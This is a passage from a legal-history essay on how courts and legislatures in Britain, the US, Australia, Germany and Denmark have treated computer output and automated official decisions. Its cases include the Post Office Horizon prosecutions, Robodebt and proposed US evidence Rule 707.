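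Congress amended the rule in November 1990 to let an agency skip independent verification in some cases. The agency's Data Integrity Board, an internal committee that oversees matching, had to find that the information was limited to people's identity and the amount of benefits the supplying agency had paid them, and that there was "a high degree of confidence" that it was accurate. The person still received a notice and a chance to object.

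The statute bases the exception on the reliability of particular records, not on the objectivity of computers in general. This is sensible as far as it goes, since an agency should know how much it has paid someone, but the statute does not require a measured error rate. For family welfare payments, Medicaid and food stamps, Congress even let the exception apply for a time without a finding of accuracy, unless the responsible agency's board found a lack of confidence in the records' accuracy. Cost may also have been a reason for the exception, since the amendment was part of that year's budget act.

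### Did Europe and the United States see computers differently?

The legal scholar Meg Leta Jones argues in *The right to a human in the loop* (2017) that European law treats a decision made by a machine alone as a threat to human dignity, and so gives people a right to have a human involved. In Jones's account, American law encouraged full automation on the view that computers are fairer and more objective than people.

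Credit decisions are the best evidence for this contrast. The Senate committee behind the 1976 credit law thought a well-made score was fairer than a loan officer's impressions, and a lender could refuse an applicant on the score alone if it gave reasons. In 1992 the Commission considered the same practice and accepted that a computer could approve loans, but it wanted safeguards before a refusal, such as delaying the answer until someone had made a "flesh-and-blood" study of the case. The difference persisted in the "safe harbor" terms for transferring personal data that the EU and the United States agreed in 2000, in which Bygrave found nothing like Article 15.

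Bygrave's later chapter, *Machine Learning, Cognitive Sovereignty and Data Protection Rights*, supports Jones's view of Europe. It describes fear for human dignity as the main concern behind each generation of these rules, with machine error and discrimination as additional concerns. On that view, distrust of apparently objective output was only part of the motive. But the Commission's own explanations in 1990 and 1992 were about influence and responsibility, and Bygrave's 2000 article presented dignity as something one can "read into" them.

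The contrast is weaker for Europe as a whole. For most of the period before 1995, the European tradition was largely French. Djeffal cites a report that the member states' governments disagreed about whether the directive should contain any rule on automated decisions. Most European countries then adopted such a rule because the directive required it, so the rule's spread is weak evidence about their cultures.

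The 1988 Act is the main problem for Jones's account of the United States, because a Congress that simply believed computers were objective would not have required officials to verify a computer's findings. The 1976 credit law shows that Congress did not trust scores unconditionally either. Jones's contrast between American and European law holds for scores that judge or predict a person's behaviour, where American law required statistical proof and European law required human involvement. The contrast does not extend to matches between records, where the American rule was stricter.

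## 1984–2026: English courts come to presume that computers work

In 1984 Parliament barred criminal courts in England and Wales from accepting a computer printout without proof that the computer was working. Since 2000 courts have presumed that a computer was working unless there is evidence of a fault.

The presumption is a rule about proof, and magistrates, a judge or a jury still reach the verdict. But it reduces human scrutiny, because nobody has to examine the computer before the court relies on it. Prosecutors also have less reason to look for a system's faults when they need not prove that it works.

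### Section 69 of the 1984 Act

The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) reprints the old rule, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. Anyone relying on a computer-produced document had to show that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking that improper use of the computer had made the document inaccurate. They also had to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. Section 69 was stricter about machines than about people, because someone relying on a paper ledger did not have to prove that the clerk had added it up properly.

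A certificate from someone responsible for running the computer was usually enough to meet the burden. In *R v Shephard*, a 1992 shoplifting case, the House of Lords (then the highest court) accepted a store detective's evidence that the shop's tills were working. Lord Griffiths thought that courts would very rarely need an expert.

Defendants could still use section 69 to raise technical objections. In 1997 it took an appeal to the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, to settle whether breath-test readings could be used in two drink-driving cases where the machine's clock had shown the wrong time. The Lords upheld their use because the clock error did not affect the measurement of alcohol.

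### The Law Commission's reasons for repeal

The Law Commission, an independent body that recommends legal reforms, consulted on section 69 in 1995. In 1997 it recommended that Parliament repeal the section without replacing it.

Some of the Commission's reasons were practical. Computers had become so complex that certifying every part of their operation was increasingly unrealistic. A party who had received a printout from someone else's system might also know nothing about how that system ran. The Commission also objected that section 69 was inconsistent, because it applied to a printout that a party put before the court but not to one that an expert witness had used to form an opinion.

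The Commission also argued that section 69 did not address the main sources of error. It cited Colin Tapper, an Oxford law professor, who had written that most computer errors are either immediately obvious or caused by data entered wrongly. If so, proof that the computer was working would do little to show that its output was correct.

Without section 69, courts would fall back on an old presumption that mechanical instruments, such as speedometers and traffic lights, were working properly. But a speedometer has one function, which the police can test over a measured distance. An accounting network combines entries from thousands of offices and may go wrong only in particular circumstances, such as when a connection fails halfway through a payment.

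The Post Office, which brought its own prosecutions, had written to the Commission in 1995 to support a change. It considered section 69 too strict and wanted a presumption, which the defence could dispute, that the machine was in working order. The letter is evidence that a prosecutor wanted the presumption because it would make prosecutions easier, but it is weak evidence that the Post Office caused the repeal, because the Commission had already criticised section 69 in the consultation paper that the Post Office was answering. Horizon, the Post Office's later accounting system, did not yet exist, so the Post Office was not writing to protect it.

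Critics, including the software tester and former auditor James Christie, have since charged that the Commission misread its experts. They argue that specialists who said complex software was hard to verify were warning people to be careful with its output, but the Commission treated the difficulty as a reason to stop asking for verification. In 2020 the computing specialists Peter Ladkin, Bev Littlewood, Harold Thimbleby and Martyn Thomas also disputed the idea that computer errors are usually obvious. Large programs routinely contain faults that appear only in rare combinations of circumstances, and the wrong figures they produce can look correct.

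Two of the Commission's reasons for repeal, complexity and inconsistency, had nothing to do with a belief in machine objectivity. Its claim about obvious errors came closer to that belief, because the Commission was generalising about computers without giving a measured error rate. But it did not think that computer output was always right, since it expected people to enter wrong data.

Parliament repealed section 69 by passing section 60 of the Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999. The repeal took effect in April 2000, while the Post Office was installing Horizon in its branches.

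### How the presumption shifts the burden

The prosecution must still prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The presumption of correct operation affects one step in that proof by letting the prosecution put a computer's output before the court without any evidence that the computer worked. If the defence can show that the software may not have been functioning correctly, the prosecution has to prove that it was.

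Suppose Horizon shows that a branch should hold £4,000 more cash than is in the safe. The sub-postmaster, the self-employed person who runs the branch, says she did not take the money. Her denial is evidence about her own conduct, but it doesn't identify a fault in the software. To find one, she would need the system's error records, the full transaction data and reports of similar trouble at other branches. The Post Office and Fujitsu, Horizon's supplier, held all of these. She could ask for them, but the request is easier to refuse if she can't say which fault she is looking for.

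The Law Commission foresaw this difficulty and reasoned that a court could not demand more evidence than someone in the defendant's position could be expected to produce, so it might take very little to displace the presumption. This would have protected defendants if courts had applied it generously. But the 1999 Act did not require them to, and a judge who assumes that computers generally work will tend to see a vague complaint about one as an excuse.

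The assumption can mislead even when it is true. In one year, an accounting system used in 10,000 branches might create a false shortfall in 50 of them, while staff steal from another 50. The software would have worked properly in 99.5% of branches, yet half of the 100 shortfalls would be false. A court sees only branches with shortfalls, so the system's general reliability is of little help in deciding a case. The court needs to know how often the software causes a shortfall, and nobody can estimate that without looking for faults.

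### The prosecution of Seema Misra

Seema Misra ran the post office in West Byfleet, Surrey. In 2010 the Post Office prosecuted her for stealing about £75,000 that Horizon showed as missing. She had admitted false accounting, which she said was to cover shortfalls she could not explain, but she denied theft.

Misra had more help than most defendants, including a computer expert, Charles McLachlan, who suggested ways Horizon might have gone wrong but lacked the data to test them properly. Her lawyers repeatedly asked for further disclosure and asked the court to halt the case because they had not received it. The judges refused. The prosecutor told the jury that a system used in so many post offices had to be robust, an inference that the example of the 10,000 branches calls into question. The jury convicted Misra, who was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison.

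Days before the trial, a Post Office lawyer had received a note about a fault in the newer version of Horizon that was producing wrong figures at dozens of branches. The Post Office did not disclose it. The fault may not have affected Misra's accounts, which came from the older version, but knowing about it would have helped her argue that Horizon could go wrong without anyone at the branch noticing.

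Sub-postmasters established Horizon's faults only when about 550 of them sued the Post Office together. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled in the High Court that the older version of Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that faults in the system could cause shortfalls. He also found that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely. During the case the claimants obtained Fujitsu's log of known errors, which the Post Office had at first resisted handing over. The Post Office settled for £57.75 million, of which about £46 million went on legal and funding costs. Few people facing a criminal charge on their own could have paid for such an investigation.

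The Court of Appeal quashed Misra's conviction and 38 others in April 2021, and Parliament quashed most of the rest by statute in 2024. Dillon's *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal* puts the total at over 900 cases. The Post Office brought about 700 of them, and other prosecutors brought the rest. Many defendants pleaded guilty without a trial, so the total does not measure how often the presumption decided a case. Some may have pleaded guilty because they saw no way to prove the computer wrong.

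### Disclosure or the presumption?

The Ministry of Justice at first responded to calls for reform by blaming the injustice on failures of disclosure. This explanation has good support. The Court of Appeal based its 2021 decision on the Post Office's failures to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon. If Misra's lawyers had received the error records, they could have displaced the presumption, and the Post Office would have had to prove that Horizon worked.

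Section 69 might not have prevented her conviction either. Under *Shephard*, the Post Office would have needed only a witness familiar with Horizon to satisfy it, and at her trial it called a senior Fujitsu engineer, Gareth Jenkins. For years after the repeal, Fujitsu employees kept signing witness statements that the computer had been "operating properly", a phrase close to section 69's own wording. If courts had accepted such statements without question, they would have convicted the same people even with section 69 in force.

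But the presumption and the failures of disclosure are connected, because prosecutors collect the evidence they need to prove their case. If the Post Office had needed to prove in each contested case that Horizon was reliable, its lawyers would have had to ask Fujitsu for the error records, and a false assurance would have been easier to expose. Under the presumption, they could wait for the defendant to name a fault. The Court of Appeal found that the Post Office had "effectively sought to reverse the burden of proof" by treating a Horizon shortfall as a definite loss that the defendant had to explain. The presumption did not permit that, since it concerns only whether the computer worked. But when the shortfall is the main evidence of theft, it is easy to confuse presuming that the computer worked with requiring the defendant to explain the loss.

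### The 2025 call for evidence

In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for views on whether the presumption was still fit for purpose. The minister Sarah Sackman summarised it as "the computer is always right" unless someone can show otherwise, and wrote that Horizon had exposed the presumption's limits.

The ministry wanted any reform to cover evidence that software has generated, and to leave out evidence that a device has merely captured or recorded. Its examples were these:

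| Generated by software: reform could apply | Captured or recorded: presumption would stay |
|---|---|
| Accounting programs such as Horizon | Text messages, emails and social media posts |
| Automated fraud or plagiarism detection | Digital photographs and video |
| Automated reports based on entries in devices, such as hospital handhelds | Breathalyser readouts and mobile phone extraction reports |

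The distinction makes sense for a text message, because the sender chose the words and the phone only stored them. It is less convincing for a breathalyser, which calculates an alcohol level from a physical measurement. A driver who disputes the result faces much the same problem as a sub-postmaster who disputes a shortfall. A phone extraction report also depends on a program that finds and interprets the data.

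The ministry noted that computer evidence is common in driving offences, which courts handle in large numbers, and it wanted to protect "the effective functioning of the criminal justice system". It did not claim that breathalysers are more trustworthy than accounting programs, so the number of cases explains the exclusion better than a belief in machine objectivity does. Laboratories test breathalysers before the police may use them, so measured accuracy could also justify the exclusion, but the ministry did not rely on that.

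Some respondents thought courts could manage without the presumption. CILEX's *Use of evidence generated by software* (2025), from the professional body for legal executives, predicted that standard ways of proving a system's integrity would develop quickly and that practitioners would adjust. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a university research project on AI in criminal justice, regarded both section 69 and the presumption as outdated for AI systems whose outputs are probabilities. A face recognition program can be "operating properly" and still pick the wrong person, so the court also needs to know how often it does that.

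The call closed in April 2025. The ministry promised to publish a summary of the responses, but it had not posted one by September 2026.

### The 2026 amendments

In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill in the House of Lords that would bring back section 69. In the speech reprinted in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, she argued that the presumption that computers work in effect reversed the criminal burden of proof in some cases, and that software flaws were very hard for a lone defendant to detect. She withdrew the amendment after the minister, Baroness Levitt, indicated that the government was listening.

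Her second attempt, in March, was more flexible. The new amendment would have abolished the presumption but let courts admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, nobody could reasonably challenge it, or the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable (Parallel Parliament). The two amendments differ most when a defendant disputes the output but cannot point to a fault.

| Rule | Output undisputed | Output disputed, no evidence of a fault | Evidence of a fault |
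|---|---|---|---|
| Section 69 (February amendment) | Prosecution must show the computer worked | Prosecution must show the computer worked | Prosecution must show the computer worked or the fault did not matter |
| Present presumption | No proof needed | No proof needed | Prosecution must prove the computer worked |
| March amendment | No proof needed | Court must be satisfied of reliability if the challenge is reasonable | Court must be satisfied of reliability |

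Lord Arbuthnot, who had campaigned for the sub-postmasters for years, told the House that a meeting with the minister had left him with the impression that she was determined to deal with the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts run cases, instead of through the bill. He also described a letter in which she wrote that French courts require proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, German systems must meet formal test protocols, and Indian law requires authentication through a strict statutory process. Lord Arbuthnot pointed out that criminal justice in those countries had not "ground to a halt". The comparison answers the objection that requiring proof is unworkable, but authentication alone would not have exposed Horizon's errors, because a printout can be a genuine, unaltered record of a wrong calculation.

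Baroness Chakrabarti withdrew the March amendment too, trusting the minister to continue the work. The bill became law without it.

On 1 May 2026, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof that a computer was working in every case with computer output (*Minutes*, 2026). This is a strong objection to the February amendment, which would have affected every routine printout, but a much weaker one to the March amendment, which did not apply to undisputed evidence.

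The committee approved draft rules for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debate. Its *Agenda* (2026) describes the drafts as encouraging compliance with "existing statutory conditions for admissibility". Those conditions, in sections 117 and 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003, mainly concern hearsay, a statement made outside court and used as evidence of the facts stated. Where a machine's output depends on information that a person supplied, section 129 requires proof that the information was accurate. But it expressly preserves the presumption that a mechanical device was properly set or calibrated. Better compliance might therefore expose inaccurate input, the kind of error that worried the Law Commission in 1997, but it would do little about hidden software faults like those in Horizon.

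The drafts had not become law by the summer. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee had no item on computer evidence at its June meeting, and *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, made on 29 June, left the hearsay rules and the presumption unchanged.

### Proposed Rule 707 in the United States

American federal courts have been considering a rule that would require proof of reliability for some machine output. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party who calls an expert must show that the expert used sufficient data and reliable methods, and applied them reliably. A party might avoid that test by putting a program's conclusion before the jury without an expert. For example, a police employee who ran a face recognition search could report the match without knowing how the system works.

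The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. Under the proposal, "machine-generated" evidence would have to meet the Rule 702 standards if the same conclusion would have to meet them when given by a human witness. *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, by the law firm Proskauer, gives the committee's example of an AI diagnostic report offered to show that a doctor had missed a disease. The committee, which consists mainly of judges and lawyers, voted 8 to 1 to publish the proposal, with the Department of Justice voting against.

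The published rule exempted the output of simple scientific instruments, such as thermometers and scales. Like the English category of captured evidence, this exemption would spare courts from arguing about familiar devices, but whether it applies depends on how simple the device is. A breathalyser would be a borderline case, because it is familiar but runs on software. The trial lawyers' association AAJ (2026) objected that the rule was still too broad even with the exemption, and feared that it would cover evidence courts admit every day, such as location data and surveillance footage.

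Among other critics, the Department of Justice argued that Rule 702 already covered AI evidence, and the American Bar Association called the proposed Rule 707 redundant. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties, especially in criminal cases, were already using AI evidence without experts. Some opponents feared that Rule 707 would encourage the practice. The law professor Andrea Roth answered that "the status quo already allows this", in a comment quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

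In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) revised the draft instead of recommending it for adoption. The new version covers "artificial intelligence" and drops the exemption for instruments. A party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, the party could instead use other proof, such as convincing validation tests showing a low error rate. The explanatory note suggests that judges warn juries not to assume that evidence is "reliable simply because it was produced by a machine".

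The draft thus accepts measured accuracy, but not machine objectivity, as a ground for trusting evidence. The English presumption, by contrast, requires neither a test nor an expert until somebody finds a fault. However, the redraft might not have helped a defendant like Misra. It defines AI as a system that makes "predictions, recommendations or decisions", and an accounting program that adds up transactions arguably does none of these. The earlier wording was more likely to cover such a program, but most commenters disliked its breadth.

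Rule 707 was not in force in late 2026. The committee arranged for technology and legal experts to examine it at a symposium in October. According to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, the symposium would also consider whether the rule was needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project, amid concerns about the burden on litigators and disagreement over how to define AI.

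## 1998–2026: Statutes let computers make routine official decisions

The English presumption concerns what a computer's output proves in court. Some legislatures have gone further for benefits, taxes and visas by letting the output be the official decision, mostly through deeming clauses. The US Congress instead waived the requirement for a supervisor's signature on some tax penalties when a computer calculates them.

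### Britain's benefit computers

Until 1998, British law required an official to decide each claim for a social security benefit. For child benefit this had become a formality, as the minister Baroness Hollis explained in the House of Lords (Hansard, 1998). A computer calculated the awards and listed them on a schedule, which an adjudication officer signed. Legally, the officer had decided every case, but nobody had considered most of them individually. There were nearly a million such cases a year.

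Section 2 of the *Social Security Act 1998* allows a computer to make "any decision, determination or assessment" that falls to the Secretary of State under the listed benefit laws, as long as an officer is responsible for operating the computer.

Baroness Hollis, the minister, said the clause would "legitimise what happens at present". She expected automation to produce consistent results, speed up payments and free staff to check evidence and help claimants. The closest anyone came to calling the computer neutral was a joke by the welfare expert Tony Lynes, which Baroness Anelay quoted for the opposition. Lynes had asked "what could be more independent than a computer?" and then pointed out that someone has to give it instructions. Baroness Hollis laughed, and Baroness Anelay said she shared the minister's scepticism.

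Accuracy was another possible reason, because officials were making many mistakes. The chief adjudication officer had found deficiencies in 45% of the income support decisions examined, and the payment was wrong or doubtful in 40% of the cases. But the minister gave no error rate for computers. Income support also depended on more personal circumstances than child benefit did, so these figures were weak evidence of how often officials made mistakes in the cases she wanted to automate.

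Baroness Anelay proposed an amendment under which officers would use computers only for calculations and remain responsible for the decisions. She asked what redress a claimant would have if the program itself was wrong. Baroness Hollis replied that claimants would keep their rights of appeal and that ministers would answer to Parliament for the computer's decisions. Baroness Anelay withdrew the amendment.

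The minister also promised that staff would keep making decisions that needed discretion or judgement, such as whether two claimants were living together as a couple, but section 2 does not require this. Parliament has since extended the section to newer benefits, including personal independence payment, which depends on an assessment of how a disability affects someone's daily life. The wording would let a computer decide those claims too.

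The limit therefore depends largely on the department's choices and on general public law. The Department for Work and Pensions told the law reform charity JUSTICE that it automates processing steps but does not make automated decisions, according to JUSTICE's *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021). Counsel's *Good decision making AI ADM in welfare benefits* warns that if the department did automate decisions, a lack of human oversight might amount to unlawful "fettering" of discretion, which means applying a fixed rule where the law requires attention to the individual case.

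In 1997, the year before the Act, a peer tried to ban benefit decisions made solely by automatic processing, through an amendment prompted by Article 15 of the European data protection directive. The reply, recorded in Hansard's *Social Security Administration Fraud Bill*, was that the article might not cover benefit entitlement. Bygrave later discussed the same doubt in relation to pensions.

### What happens without a deeming clause

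British tax law had no equivalent of section 2, and in 2017 a company used this gap to challenge a £100 penalty for filing a return late. Lord Sales (2023) describes the case, *Khan Properties v HMRC*, in *Information Law and Automated Governance*. The law required an officer to impose the penalty, but a computer had issued it. The tribunal ruled the penalty invalid, noting that Parliament had expressly authorised computers to make benefit decisions but not to impose this penalty. In 2020 Parliament changed the law retrospectively so that the tax authority could use a computer for anything an officer could do.

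The lack of a deeming clause can also hurt the citizen. In the Australian case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a taxpayer received a computer-generated letter that appeared to settle how much he owed. The tax office later said he owed more. Most of the judges held that the letter did not bind the tax office because it was not a decision, which requires a "mental process of reaching a conclusion". Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal meaning of a decision had to adapt to automation. If a deeming clause had covered the letter, the taxpayer might have been able to hold the tax office to it.

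Both disputes were about whether the output counted as an official's decision, and neither turned on whether it was correct.

### Certificates for Australia's visa programs

The Parliament of Australia's *Migration Legislation Amendment (Electronic Transactions and Methods of Notification) Act 2001* (2001) went further by inserting section 495A into the Migration Act. The section lets the minister arrange for computer programs to make decisions and exercise powers under much of visa law, and treats the results as the minister's own. It does not exclude discretionary decisions or refusals.

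The same Act lets an officer sign a certificate that a program was "functioning correctly" at a given time. In court the certificate is prima facie evidence, so it stands unless someone produces evidence against it. Under the Act, a program functions correctly if its results comply with the law and would have been valid if they had come from the minister. The officer is therefore certifying a legal conclusion and need not have tested the software.

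This is close to a presumption of correct operation, except that an official has to sign the certificate. A visa applicant who disputes the certificate would have much the same trouble finding evidence as a sub-postmaster disputing Horizon. However, courts generally presume that human officials have acted lawfully too, so the certificate may only give the program similar treatment.

An officer can also certify that the program was not working correctly. The minister may then replace its decision with one that is better for the applicant, but has no duty to consider doing so, even if the applicant asks.

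The immigration department has relied on section 495A for more than simple checks. In 2012 it cited the section as its authority for using a program to invite people to apply for skilled visas (Parliament of Australia's *Question Taken on Notice*, 2012). More recently it confirmed that computer-assisted processing had been part of the visa system for over 20 years and was used in decisions to grant student visas (The Koala News' *Home Affairs confirms computer assisted processing used in student visa system*).

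Huggins's *Addressing Disconnection* lists more than 20 Australian statutes that authorise computers to make decisions, on subjects from child support to biosecurity. A Senate committee now examines new clauses of this kind. In the Parliament of Australia's *Principle iii guideline inadequate review of decisions*, the committee warns that a program may apply fixed criteria inflexibly where officials should consider the merits of the case. It expects ministers to address a set of questions when they introduce a bill with such a clause. iTnews' *Gov asked to explain automated decision plans in migration, biosecurity* reports that the committee has pressed ministers on migration and biosecurity measures in particular.

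### American tax penalties without a supervisor

In 1998 Congress added section 6751(b) to the Internal Revenue Code, which requires an Internal Revenue Service (IRS) employee who first decides on a penalty to get written approval from their immediate supervisor. Section 6751(b)(2)(B) exempts penalties "automatically calculated through electronic means".

The Senate Finance Committee wanted penalties imposed only where appropriate and "not as a bargaining chip". It worried that an examiner might threaten a penalty to make a taxpayer settle. A program has no motive to do this, so an exemption for programs fits the purpose of the rule. On this reading, Congress relied on programs having no stake in the outcome and did not need to assume that their results were accurate.

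But the committee gave no separate reason for the exemption, and the volume of penalties is another good explanation. The IRS imposes tens of millions of civil penalties a year, too many for supervisors to study each one. Congress also exempted the ordinary penalties for filing or paying late, even if a person calculates them. This suggests Congress was trying to spare supervisors from reviewing routine penalties, whether or not a computer calculated them.

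In *Walquist v. Commissioner* (2019), the US Tax Court applied the exemption to a larger penalty. An IRS program had picked out a married couple's return, calculated the extra tax and added a 20% penalty for substantially understating their tax. No examiner reviewed the return before the notice went out, and no supervisor approved the penalty. The court upheld the penalty because software had determined it mathematically without a human examiner. The statute's wording also supports this result, since it requires approval from the supervisor of "the individual" who made the determination, and no individual had made this one.

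For most people, an understatement is substantial if it exceeds both $5,000 and 10% of the correct tax. If someone owes $30,000 and reports $22,000, the $8,000 understatement passes both tests, and the 20% penalty is $1,600. A program can calculate this without judgement. But the taxpayer can escape the penalty by showing reasonable cause and good faith, for example by proving that they gave a competent accountant full information and followed the accountant's bad advice. The return does not contain those facts, so the program cannot take them into account.

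Treasury regulations issued in December 2024 partly deal with this problem. If the taxpayer challenges the automated notice and an IRS employee considers the response before the penalty becomes final, the exemption no longer applies and a supervisor must approve the penalty. A taxpayer who does not reply gets no such review. Congress was more cautious about benefits in 1988, when it required officials to verify a computer match before cutting someone's payments, even if the person did not object.

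### Germany's test and Denmark's drafting policy

Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's general law on administrative procedure has allowed an authority to issue a fully automated decision only if another legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgement.

In German law, an authority has discretion when it can choose what to do once the facts are established, for example when a statute says it "may" close an unsafe restaurant. A margin of judgement means that the courts will not fully re-examine an authority's evaluation, such as an examiner's mark for an essay.

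The test rules out fewer decisions than it seems to. German courts fully re-examine how authorities apply many vague terms, such as whether a trader is "unreliable". An authority applying such a term so has no margin of judgement in the technical sense, even though it has to weigh evidence about a person's character. The wording of Section 35a would therefore allow a computer to decide whether a trader is unreliable, if another law permitted it.

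Under section 24 of the same German Act, an authority that uses automation must consider relevant facts a person supplies that the automated procedure would not have found. Tax law separately allows software to assess a return unless there is a reason for an official to handle it. Taxpayers can create such a reason by writing in a field provided for the purpose, and the system must also select some returns at random for officials to check.

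*HMRC v Tooth* (2021), a British case that Lord Sales discusses, shows why the free-text field is useful. A taxpayer had entered a loss in the wrong box and explained it in the white space on the form. The tax authority argued that the return contained a deliberate inaccuracy, partly because a computer would read each box separately. The Supreme Court disagreed. It reasoned that words do not change their meaning because a computer reads them, and that it was more realistic to say the computer had made the mistake.

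In January 2018 all the parties in Denmark's parliament agreed that new laws should be "digital-ready", and since that July ministries have had to assess their bills against a set of principles. One is that legislation should allow cases to be fully or partly automated, which means using objective criteria where suitable. The policy still allows professional judgement where a case needs it.

"Objective" here describes criteria that a program can check against recorded facts. Suppose a law gives free bus travel to children who live "unreasonably far" from school. A digital-ready version might say "more than 6 kilometres". Officials and software would then treat equal distances alike, and parents could predict the decision. But a child who lives 5.8 kilometres away along a dangerous road would not qualify, although an official might have accepted the claim under the old wording. Parliament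 has still made a contestable choice about what matters, in advance and for every child.

The German test rules out automating decisions that involve discretion, whereas the Danish policy can remove the discretion so that a decision can be automated. Neither depends on a belief that computers are neutral. Denmark's parties wanted simpler rules and less bureaucracy, and they had seen software struggle with complicated rules. In 2015 the government had shut down EFI, a debt-collection system that had trouble handling the many kinds of public debt and had collected some of it unlawfully.

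### Robodebt: correct arithmetic from the wrong facts

Somebody has to establish the facts even when a decision follows fixed rules and may seem to need no human reviewer. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began full operation in 2016, looked for people who had been overpaid benefits and calculated how much they had to repay.

Under Australian law, these benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight. The scheme compared people's reported earnings with annual figures from the tax office. When the two differed, the person was asked for evidence, sometimes about work done more than six years before. If they did not supply it, the program could average the annual income and treat the result as their earnings for every fortnight.

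A person might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then lose the job and claim benefits for the second half.

| | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Claims benefits | No | Yes |
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings the program assumes | A$500 | A$500 |

The person earned A$13,000 over the year, and A$13,000 divided by 26 is A$500, so the tax data and the division are both correct. But the program treats the person as having failed to report A$500 of earnings in every fortnight on benefits. Under a simplified rule that cuts the benefit by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the program would calculate an overpayment of A$200 for each of the 13 fortnights, or A$2,600 in total, even though the person owes nothing.

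Averaging can also err in the claimant's favour. If the same person had been entitled to claim all year, the correct reduction would be A$450 in each of the 13 working fortnights, or A$5,850. Averaging would reduce the benefit by A$200 in each of 26 fortnights, or A$5,200. The method is only reliable for people with steady earnings, and many people on benefits move in and out of work.

An official following the same instructions would have made the same error, and officials had used averaging in some cases before the scheme. Section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act did not make averaging lawful either. Services Australia's *Social Security Guide* gives the section's title as "Secretary may arrange for use of computer programs to make decisions". The section lets a program make the department head's decisions, but the program must still apply the law correctly.

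Automation and the removal of manual checks made the error much more common. Huggins reports that staff had pursued about 20,000 discrepancies a year, while the new system generated 20,000 notices a week. The system had sent over a million initial letters by April 2019. Like the Post Office with Horizon, the government in effect expected people to disprove a computer's figure, though the law required the government to establish the debt.

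In November 2019 the Federal Court declared one such debt invalid because averaged income was not "probative material", meaning evidence capable of proving the debt. The government consented to the order and stopped relying on averages alone. In 2021 the same court approved a class action settlement and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.73 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected A$751 million of it. The settlement was worth at least A$1.8 billion, mostly in refunds and cancelled debts. In 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

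### What the Royal Commission found

A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on Robodebt in July 2023. Its head, the former judge Catherine Holmes, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Much of the report is about decisions that ministers and officials made after receiving the relevant warnings.

In 2014, lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised that the proposed use of averaging did not fit the legislation. Early in 2015, officials told the minister, Scott Morrison, that the law would have to change. The proposal that went to Cabinet soon afterwards omitted the need for a law change and projected savings of more than A$1 billion. The commission found that Morrison, who later became prime minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled by failing to ask why the advice had changed. He rejects the finding.

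Officials also had a better source of facts in employers' payroll records. Before the scheme, staff could use legal powers to get these records, but that took time. Under Robodebt, the department largely left the people it was pursuing to find their old payslips. When tribunal members ruled against averaging, the department did not appeal, and so avoided a more authoritative ruling. In 2018 an outside law firm advised that averaging was unlawful, and officials left the advice in draft.

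The expected savings and a reluctance to give ministers unwelcome news explain these choices better than a belief in machine objectivity, which the choices did not require. Some officials may also have trusted the figures because a computer produced them, but the strongest evidence in the report concerns people who had reason to know that the method was unlawful.

In the example, a human reviewer would have seen at once that the A$2,600 debt was false if they had looked at the payslips, but would have approved it if they had been told to accept the average.

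### The case for automation

The American legal scholar Cary Coglianese argues that existing administrative law can accommodate a largely automated government. Much of that law exists to keep officials within the powers legislatures give them, because officials sometimes neglect their instructions, favour an industry or take bribes. A program pursues the objective its designers set, so Coglianese thinks automation could make government more accountable if the designers answer to the public. Automation may also lead legislatures to write clearer laws, because programmers need precise goals.

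On transparency, Coglianese compares software to a thermometer. An agency that fines a food company for storing food at the wrong temperature has to show that its thermometer is accurate, but need not explain how it works. The agency could likewise justify an algorithm by explaining its purpose and testing its results against those of the current process. This argument depends on measuring accuracy, and it is a good answer to the claim that an official must understand every step of a program. But Robodebt would have failed such a test, because a comparison with real payslips from a few hundred people in irregular work would have shown that its averages were wrong.

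Lord Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, sees four advantages in automation. It is fast and cheap, it can be more accurate than people, it can leave a record of how it reached each result, and it can apply rules consistently. Consistency is hard for an official handling immigration or welfare claims, who cannot compare each one with every earlier decision. For accuracy, he cites research in Durham, where a tool predicted reoffending better than experienced police officers. That research tested one tool on one task, so it does not show that software for deciding welfare claims will be accurate.

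Lord Sales gives as much weight to the risks, which include opacity, mistakes and the loss of a person who can show empathy and respect. He doubts that an automatic parking fine insults anyone's dignity, at least if the driver can contest it. For harder cases, he suggests that a dissatisfied person first give the system more detail, and that the case go to an official if they are still unhappy. This would save staff time, but it would miss people who never complain, such as the many Robodebt recipients who simply paid. Coglianese shares the concern about empathy and thinks an automated government will have to preserve chances for people to speak to a human being.

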